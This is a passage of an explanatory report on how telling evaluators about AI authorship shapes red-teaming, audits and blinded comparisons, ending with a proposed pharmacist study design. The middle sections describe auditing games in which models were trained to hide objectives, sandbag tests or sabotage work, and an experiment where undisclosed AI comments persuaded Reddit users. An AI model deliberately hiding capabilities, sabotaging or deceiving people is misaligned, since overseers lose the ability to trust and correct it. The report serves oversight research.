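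Annotators then judged the conversations, and NIST combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. It published scores for three applications as examples.

| Application | Guardrail violations: red teaming | Guardrail violations: field testing | All annotators' judgments: red teaming | All annotators' judgments: field testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
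| Television guide | 5.40 | 3.26 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 4.24 | 2.50 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

Scores for guardrail violations were higher in red teaming for all three applications, as expected when people are trying to cause violations. The annotators' combined scores differed by less than half a point. Evaluators who try to break particular rules may therefore learn more about those rules than about the general quality of the answers.

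NIST also tested each application with a short list of scripted prompts, and the meal planner's combined score on these was 6.30, far worse than with either the red teamers or the field testers. The script included a series of changing dietary needs, so a few well-chosen questions may have exposed more problems than free exploration did. These are only example scores, though, and NIST is still developing ways to show their uncertainty. The red teamers had also signed up for a public contest and may have differed from the field testers in skill and motivation.

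The annotators' answers show how hard it can be to confirm a failure. When asked whether a conversation broke a guardrail, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, and could not decide 111 times. "Yes" made up 29% of the definite answers, but 18% (49 of 267) of the judgments that NIST lists as calibrated. The two sets may cover different conversations, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about a count of unconfirmed violations.

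NIST asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and whether anything harmful had happened outside the assigned scenario. The answers give the number of attempts and may reveal faults that nobody had listed. Comparing the claimed successes with the annotators' verdicts would also show how many were real. But the pilot, like Microsoft's account, included no systems known to be sound.

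### Searching for a planted fault

Safety researchers can check evaluators' findings against a known answer by training a fault into a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal, then had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. Three teams found the objective. The fourth team, which did not, had ordinary access to the model but could not see its internal workings or training data.

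A team is much less likely to name the right objective by luck than to guess correctly that something is wrong, so three successes out of four is good evidence of real detection. But every team examined the same faulty model, so the audit can't show whether a team would also have wrongly reported a sinister objective in a sound one.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included sound models for this reason in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately hides what it can do, for example by doing badly on a test. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A team of three or four auditors knew what kind of fault to look for but not which models had it. They had 160 person-hours for a first phase and 80 more for a second, in which they could also retrain the models.

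In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two that were not saboteurs. One person had two hours to tell which were which, with help from an AI agent that had already run about 2,100 test conversations with the models.

| Audit | Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged |
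|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sabotage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

In the first phase of the sandbagging audit, the auditors thought each of the three sound models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. They were also confident that only one of the five models should be deployed, but that model was one of the two sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their stated confidence, but the verdicts would still be wrong. If the auditors had published only a list of suspects, it would have named four models, only one of which was sandbagging.

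The researchers who prepared the models had made the sound ones hard to clear of suspicion. One overused double negatives, and another switched between languages while reasoning. The third was a small model padded to look like a large one, so its ordinary scores could be mistaken for those of a large model deliberately underperforming. Auditors who expect concealment can easily read such oddities as signs of it, which may be confirmation bias. In the second phase, the auditors got better evidence on one sandbagger and one sound model, but they also dropped their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger.

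The saboteurs were easier to catch because their training had not taught them to hide. Treutlein and colleagues chose them as a basic test of the company's auditing process. Someone guessing at random would sort all five models correctly once in 32 tries, or once in ten if they knew that exactly three were saboteurs. A perfect score is therefore encouraging, but five models are too few to establish a reliable error rate.

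The AI agent's own summaries and average scores pointed to only one saboteur. The human auditor found the other two by reading individual conversations that the agent had scored as most concerning. These contained clear examples of sabotage that had been lost among thousands of other conversations. Knowing which conversations to read helped the auditor, who would have gained little from being told again that the subject was an AI.

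Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposes AI agents as stand-ins for human auditors, because expert auditors are scarce and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used such an agent on 56 models, each with a planted behaviour such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

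Those success rates count a single correct guess out of ten as a success, and the agent knew there was a planted behaviour to find. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but it rewards an auditor for suspecting many things. The tests also included no models without a planted behaviour, so they could not measure false alarms.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied what human red teamers know about their target. Researchers could tell one group of testers only that the target is an AI, tell another how it tends to fail, and tell a third nothing. The existing evidence from red teaming shows that informed people can find serious faults and can also badly misjudge sound systems, but it can't show how much either result depends on what they were told.

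### Comparing answers without names

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare AI models. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the names. Visitors are informed evaluators in that they know both answers come from AIs, but they don't know which companies' models they are judging. This stops them from voting for a famous name, much as the unlabelled condition did in the literary experiment described earlier.

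The site turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model would beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means voters should prefer model A about 64% of the time. The rating measures preference, so it mixes correctness with everything else people like in an answer. Long answers with headings and bullet points tend to win votes. In 2024, the site's operators introduced a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, and several models changed places.

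Blinding can also fail because of style. A regular visitor may recognise a model by phrases it overuses or its tendency to end with a question, and may then vote for the company rather than the answer. The same can happen when names are removed from a comparison between people and AI. Experienced freelancers in the study by Russell and colleagues recognised AI articles partly by words that the models overused, and graders with similar experience might do the same.

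Medical researchers use blinded graders to compare chatbots with physicians. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors playing patients consult by text chat with either a Google system called AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians. Neither the actors nor the specialists who graded the consultations knew whether AMIE or a physician had conducted them. Across 159 cases, the specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy and manner with patients.

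The blinding makes it less likely that the grades reflect a bias for or against AI. The comparison still isn't neutral, because physicians rarely diagnose patients by typing, while producing fluent text is what a language model does best. Graders can also guess the source from an answer's length. In an earlier comparison of written answers to patients' questions, Ayers and colleagues (2023) removed phrases in which the chatbot referred to being an AI, but its answers still averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians'.

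Graders who correctly guess the source of an answer are no longer blind, even if nobody told them. Those who guess wrongly may mark a physician down for faults they expect from an AI. Researchers can't tell from a high rating which happened, so they need to check separately whether the blinding worked.

A less obvious drawback of blinding is that it can remove a grader's reason to check for certain faults. Suppose two equally skilled and unprejudiced graders review a chatbot's answer that recommends a drug and cites a clinical trial that doesn't exist. A grader who knows that a language model wrote the answer, and that such models sometimes invent references, might look the trial up. A blind grader may assume that a colleague wrote the answer and had no reason to make up a source, and so give it a high mark for being well supported.

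Researchers can avoid this by telling every grader to check references, doses and calculations in all the answers. Graders then know which faults to look for without knowing which answers are more likely to have them. This takes time and only covers faults the researchers thought to list. A grader who knew that a model wrote an answer might think to check for others, such as agreement with a patient's mistaken theory, because models often go along with the user.

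### AI comments that nobody disclosed

Blinded graders usually know that they are taking part in an evaluation. People who come across undisclosed AI in daily life have no such cue, and an experiment on Reddit suggests that they notice little. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a forum of nearly 4 million members. Users post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

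*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' extended abstract, reports that they commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that had not been deleted. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments earned a delta 17% of the time, comments tailored to the poster's inferred age, sex, politics and other traits 18%, and comments in the style of the forum 9%. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time.

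The random assignment allows a fair comparison among the three kinds of AI comment, but not between those and the human comments. The researchers avoided posts that needed recent knowledge, and their software chose the best of 16 drafts for each reply, whereas the human figure includes hasty comments by anyone who chose to reply. No group of posters learned that the comments came from an AI, so the experiment can't show what disclosure would have changed.

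The abstract also reports that users "never raised concerns" that an AI might have written the comments. This fits Zhu and Molnar's finding that people rarely suspect AI in everyday messages, and this evidence comes from real discussions instead of invented emails.

The experiment deceived Reddit users who had not agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers approached its moderators only after they had finished collecting data. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment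 "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people, which could damage the forum.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended the study, saying the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university later promised a detailed investigation and that the researchers decided not to publish.

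Even taken at face value, the absence of complaints doesn't show that nobody noticed. For a complaint to be recorded, a member had to see the comment, suspect an AI, think it worth mentioning and do so where the researchers would find it. The forum has extensive rules to keep discussion civil, so someone with a suspicion may have stayed silent, reported it privately or stopped replying. Others may have suspected an AI and not minded, because they wanted a good counterargument from any source.

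Some comments may have had few readers. Reddit's spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without telling its owner, so silence under a hidden comment isn't evidence of how readers judged it. The filters evidently found something suspicious about accounts that, as far as the researchers knew, no person had challenged, but they may have reacted to posting patterns that a reader of one comment can't see.

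If an event never occurs in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so the absence of complaints under 1,061 posts is compatible with a true complaint rate of up to about 0.3%. If only one suspicion in 50 led to a visible complaint, someone could have suspected an AI under as many as 14% of the posts. The one-in-50 figure is invented, and the experiment provides no way to estimate the real one because the researchers never asked readers who they thought had written the comments.

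## Designing an evaluation: what to tell evaluators and when

Medical researchers have considered for decades what the people who judge a treatment should know, and forensic scientists have more recently taken up the same question. Both fields have measured how potentially biasing information affects evaluators. Their methods apply to AI evaluation better than their numerical results do.

### Blinded assessors in medical trials

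In a clinical trial of a wound treatment, an assessor who knows which patients had the new treatment may be more inclined to judge that their wounds have healed. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues) analysed 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which some assessors knew the treatment, others did not, and both groups judged the same outcome.

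An odds ratio divides the odds of failure with the new treatment by the odds without it, so a lower figure makes the treatment look better. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). For example, if both groups of assessors agreed that half of the comparison patients failed to heal, and the blinded odds ratio was 0.80, blinded assessors would count 44% of the treated patients as failures, while typical unblinded assessors would count 34%.

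It took very few changed verdicts to produce this gap. The two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying a median of 3% of a trial's patients would have removed the gap. High agreement between graders therefore doesn't prove that a comparison is fair.

Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients, but they also recorded 18% fewer in the comparison groups, so some of the gap may not be favouritism. The assessors could also differ in other ways, for instance if one examined wounds directly and the other judged photographs.

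Other estimates are smaller. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three reviews, covering 83 trials, that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial, and got a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). Comparisons between blinded trials and separate unblinded ones gave 0.82, but the only study with an adjusted estimate found 1.04, or no exaggeration. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports 1.01 for studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, which covered 858 trials, found that unblinded assessors made no detectable difference to estimates of a drug's harms (1.00, 0.94 to 1.07), even when the harms were a matter of judgment.

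These ratios don't predict the size of the bias in an AI evaluation. Trial assessors often hope that a new treatment works, whereas people who evaluate AI may be hopeful, hostile or indifferent, so their bias could favor the AI or count against it. The trials also had no standard of accuracy other than the blinded verdict, so they can't show whether knowing the treatment ever helped an assessor notice something real, which is the possibility that matters most for finding faults. But the trials do give a good reason to hide the source when comparing the quality of AI and human work, especially if graders have to rely on judgment.

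### Recording a judgment before the context arrives

Blinding can't solve every problem in forensic science, because examiners need some of the information that could bias them. A fingerprint examiner, for example, eventually has to look at the suspect's prints. Irrelevant details can also bias examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

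*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene, writes down the result and a confidence level, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner can revise the analysis afterwards, within limits. A laboratory might allow additions but no deletions, or ask a second examiner for a blind review before anyone changes a high-confidence judgment.

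Writing down a first judgment doesn't stop later information from changing the final one. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) gave 252 people involved in death investigation autopsy photographs from four shootings and background information suggesting suicide or homicide. Participants couldn't go back and change an answer, but in later answers they changed their minds in 45.4% of decisions when they saw the background after the photographs, and in 16.3% when they saw it first.

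Seeing the photographs first did not make the final verdicts more independent of the background information. When the background suggested suicide, 94 of the 99 final verdicts of suicide or homicide were suicide if it came last, compared with 59 of 79 if it came first. When it suggested homicide, about 95% of these verdicts were homicide in either order. The judgment locked before the background was shown is still useful as a record of what the photographs alone suggested. Following the background wasn't necessarily a mistake, because it is legitimate evidence about how someone died, just as "an AI wrote this" can be a good reason to look up a reference.

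Evaluators may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), 3 of 11 examiners worked out which cases were mock, and a 2025 analysis found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had identified a case as mock. Other researchers dispute that analysis, and the journal that published it is investigating. Still, anyone who lets evaluators answer "can't tell" should decide beforehand how to score it, or the most cautious evaluators will look like the most accurate.

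### Four groups checking the same answers

Suppose a hospital wants to know what to tell the pharmacists who check a chatbot's answers about drug doses. It could randomly assign pharmacists to four groups and give every group the same answers to check.

| Group | What the pharmacists read | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|
| No label | Instructions for checking the answers | A baseline |
| May be AI | The same, plus a note that some answers may come from an AI | The effect of a warning |
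| Is AI | The same, plus the true source of each answer | The effect of knowing the source |
| Is AI, with known weaknesses | The same as "Is AI", plus a list of the chatbot's usual errors | The effect of specific information |

Comparing "Is AI" with "No label" shows the effect of disclosure, and comparing the last two groups shows the effect of adding the list of weaknesses. The hospital could also give a fifth group the list without any sources, to see whether it works just as well.

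The set needs answers with planted faults and sound answers of similar length and difficulty. The chatbot should write some and pharmacists the rest, with faults equally common in both so that evaluators don't learn during the test that one source is worse. Including human answers makes the "may be AI" note true and shows how often evaluators mistake a person for an AI. The main comparison should use only the chatbot's answers, because a human label can raise trust, as it did in the fallacy experiment described earlier.

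In a fair test of the list, about half of the planted faults should be absent from the list, and some sound answers should resemble the errors it describes. If the chatbot tends to confuse milligrams with micrograms, for example, the test should include a correct answer about a drug dosed in micrograms.

A pharmacist evaluating answers should get credit for catching a planted error only if they point to it and explain what is wrong. Otherwise, a pharmacist who rejected an answer for its "robotic" tone would get credit for spotting a wrong dose.

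The software should log how long pharmacists spend on each answer, which references they open and any questions they ask the chatbot. For a few randomly chosen questions, it could first ask them what fault they suspect and which reply would count against that suspicion. The Turing-test researchers had no such record, so they couldn't tell biased questions from idle ones. If pharmacists question the chatbot live, other people should also judge the saved transcripts, to help separate skill in asking questions from skill in judging the answers.

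Pharmacists will report faults that nobody planted, and some will be real. Two specialists should check each of these reports independently, without knowing which group it came from. A third can settle disagreements, as a gastroenterologist did in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*. The specialists should also check a random sample of passages that no one flagged. Otherwise, the group that flags the most passages will seem to find the most unplanted faults partly because its reports prompted the most checking.

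### Testing whether the blinding held

Removing an AI's name doesn't necessarily blind evaluators. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three physicians compare ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about medicines with answers from other physicians. The researchers shuffled the answers and deleted phrases that identified the chatbot, yet each evaluator recognised at least 69 of the chatbot's 70 answers. Length alone was a strong clue, since the chatbot's median answer was 186 words and the physicians' was 77. The evaluators reported far more factual errors in the chatbot's answers. Many were surely real, but recognising the chatbot may also have made the evaluators look harder for errors.

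Giving all the answers a similar length and layout removes some clues about their source. But if the hospital edits a rambling answer into a crisp one, it is no longer testing the answer its staff would see.

The hospital should therefore ask pharmacists who or what they think wrote each answer, how sure they are and why. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, physicians guessed each answer's source only after rating its quality and marking whether it could be harmful. That order keeps the question about source from influencing the rating of the same answer. But the question would still alert pharmacists to the possibility of AI authorship before they rated the next answer, so the hospital should ask it only after they have locked all their judgments.

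A small blinding check can fail to detect that evaluators recognize the source of the answers. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, three orthodontists scored 30 answers and then guessed which of three models had written each one. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the study concludes that the blinding held. But with only 30 guesses, a score of 47% is compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 65%.

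Correct guesses are also ambiguous. A pharmacist may recognise the chatbot's style and judge the answer accordingly, or may find an invented reference and conclude that an AI wrote it. Dropping everyone who guessed correctly could therefore remove the sharpest evaluators from the unlabelled group. It is better to keep the groups as assigned and treat poor blinding as diluting the effect. If 30% of the unlabelled group believe that an AI wrote the answers and act on that belief, a true difference of 15 percentage points will be measured as 10.5, and the study will need about twice as many judgments to detect it.

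### The ethics of false labels

Researchers can run the four-group design without false labels. They need false labels only for narrower questions, such as whether a label changes judgments regardless of the work's real source. They can test this by swapping the labels on AI and human work.

In *AI in the Hot Seat*, Cicek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told 30 experienced cardiologists that they were comparing the knowledge of "twelve fellows". Seven of the twelve were AI models. The cover story made the graders less likely to look for AI, but it also falsely labelled the models as human, which may have raised their scores. The graders had agreed to take part without knowing what they would be grading.

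Researchers can often hide less from evaluators. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* describes a study in which researchers truthfully told evaluators that all the answers came from AI systems and concealed only which ones. That works for ranking models but not for comparing AI with people. There, a consent form can explain that some details of how the answers were produced will stay hidden until the end of the study. This is honest, though it may make a few participants suspicious.

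Experiments with false labels should at least let people withdraw once they know the truth. For *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) recruited 264 people in Japan to rate written messages. After the first ratings, they revealed the purpose of the study and offered full pay to anyone who wanted to leave, and three people did. But the researchers continued to deceive participants after that, telling them that AI had produced anywhere from 0% to 100% of a text when it had written all of the texts.

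The hospital should also keep planted faults away from real patients and tell pharmacists at the end which doses were wrong, so that nobody goes back to work remembering a wrong dose as correct.

### A blind pass, then an informed pass

Nakano and colleagues used *staged disclosure*, in which the same people judge the work before and after learning its source. Their participants thought less of a text's supposed author as the share attributed to AI rose. Some gave plausible reasons that can't have been right. One person, told that AI had produced 40% of a text, felt that the AI had handled the technical side and the human had handled the emotional side. No human had written any of it, and the researchers had chosen the "AI" sentences at random.

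At the hospital, pharmacists would check every answer blind, mark any faults and record their confidence. The software would lock those judgments and then reveal the sources. In a second pass, the pharmacists could add or withdraw marks, giving a reason each time, while the first set stayed on file. The hospital would use the locked judgments to compare the chatbot with human pharmacists, and the second pass to catch faults the first had missed. Changes between the two passes would show where disclosure may have improved or worsened the judgments.

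A second reading would probably turn up more faults even without disclosure, so a random half of the pharmacists should do it without learning the sources. Suppose both halves catch 60% of the faults at first, and then the informed half reaches 75% and the other half 68%. Disclosure accounts for 7 points of the informed half's 15-point gain, and the second reading for the other 8. The same subtraction works for false alarms. Telling the comparison half that the answers contain "0% AI" would not be neutral, since some of Nakano's participants thought more highly of the author after reading that.

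Researchers can't reverse the order of the two passes, because evaluators can't forget a source once they know it. They can prepare two matched sets of answers, have everyone judge one blind and then the other informed, and switch the sets for half of the evaluators. This cancels out any difference in difficulty between the sets. Practice and fatigue still build up from the first set to the second, so another group has to judge both sets blind. All blind judgments should come before any disclosure. Nakano's participants learned the AI share after rating each text, so by the second text they knew what the study was about.

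*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret without these controls. Five physicians rated AI answers knowing the source, then later rated other AI answers blind. The median rating was 4 out of 5 both times (p = 0.90). But the physicians questioned the models themselves in the first stage, and researchers questioned them in the second. The medical questions also differed, and the blind stage always came last. Any of these differences could have hidden an effect of knowing the source.

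### How many evaluators the test needs

The number of independent judgments needed in each group to detect a difference between two rates is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Each group needs about 150 judgments of faulty answers to detect a rise in hits from 60% to 75%, and about 155 judgments of sound answers to detect a rise in false alarms from 20% to 34%.

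Judgments by the same pharmacist aren't independent, because some people flag more than others. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from such differences between people. If each pharmacist judges m answers of a kind, the required number grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 20 answers and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 293 judgments of faulty answers and 302 of sound ones. If every pharmacist judges 20 of each, each group needs 16 pharmacists, or 64 in all. A correlation of 0.10 would raise this to 23 per group, so the correlation is worth estimating in a pilot.

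A study of this size can detect a change in either rate but may be too small to show that evaluators became sharper. In the invented example near the start, group A's d' was 1.52, compared with 1.10 for the blind group. Detecting that difference takes about 335 faulty and 335 sound judgments per group, or 33 pharmacists per group after the same adjustment. With only 16 per group, the hospital might find significantly more hits and no significant rise in false alarms, but still be unable to tell whether the pharmacists were sharper or just more willing to flag.

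Comparing three groups with the unlabelled one raises the risk of a false positive, and a simple correction for this requires about a third more judgments. The hospital should also draw the answers each pharmacist judges from a larger pool, because a result based on the same 20 faults might depend on quirks of those faults. The analysis can then allow for differences between answers as well as between people.

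### Choosing what to tell evaluators

Few organisations need all four groups for routine work. The right instructions depend on what the evaluation is for.

| Purpose | What to tell evaluators | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing AI and human quality | Nothing about the source, and the same checklist for every item | Ratings, confirmed faults and a final guess at the source |
| Finding faults | That it is an AI, and how it tends to fail | Confirmed faults on and off the list, and false alarms on sound items |
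| Testing whether people notice AI | Nothing until the end | Unprompted remarks, then guesses about AI and human items |

For a quality comparison, the checklist should cover faults typical of each source, such as invented references and missing warnings, so that blind graders still look for them.

A team looking for faults before a release has little reason to hide the source. It should tell most testers everything it knows about the system's weaknesses and give a few only a general description, in case the briefing draws everyone's attention to the same places. It should also include some items without faults, a need shown by the false alarms in the sandbagging audit.

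To find out whether people notice AI, researchers should first ask an open question, such as whether anything about the answers seemed unusual, and only then ask about AI. The open question shows who noticed unprompted, while the direct one also picks up people who hadn't considered AI until asked. Researchers should ask both questions about human-made items too, and compare how often people suspect AI in each case.
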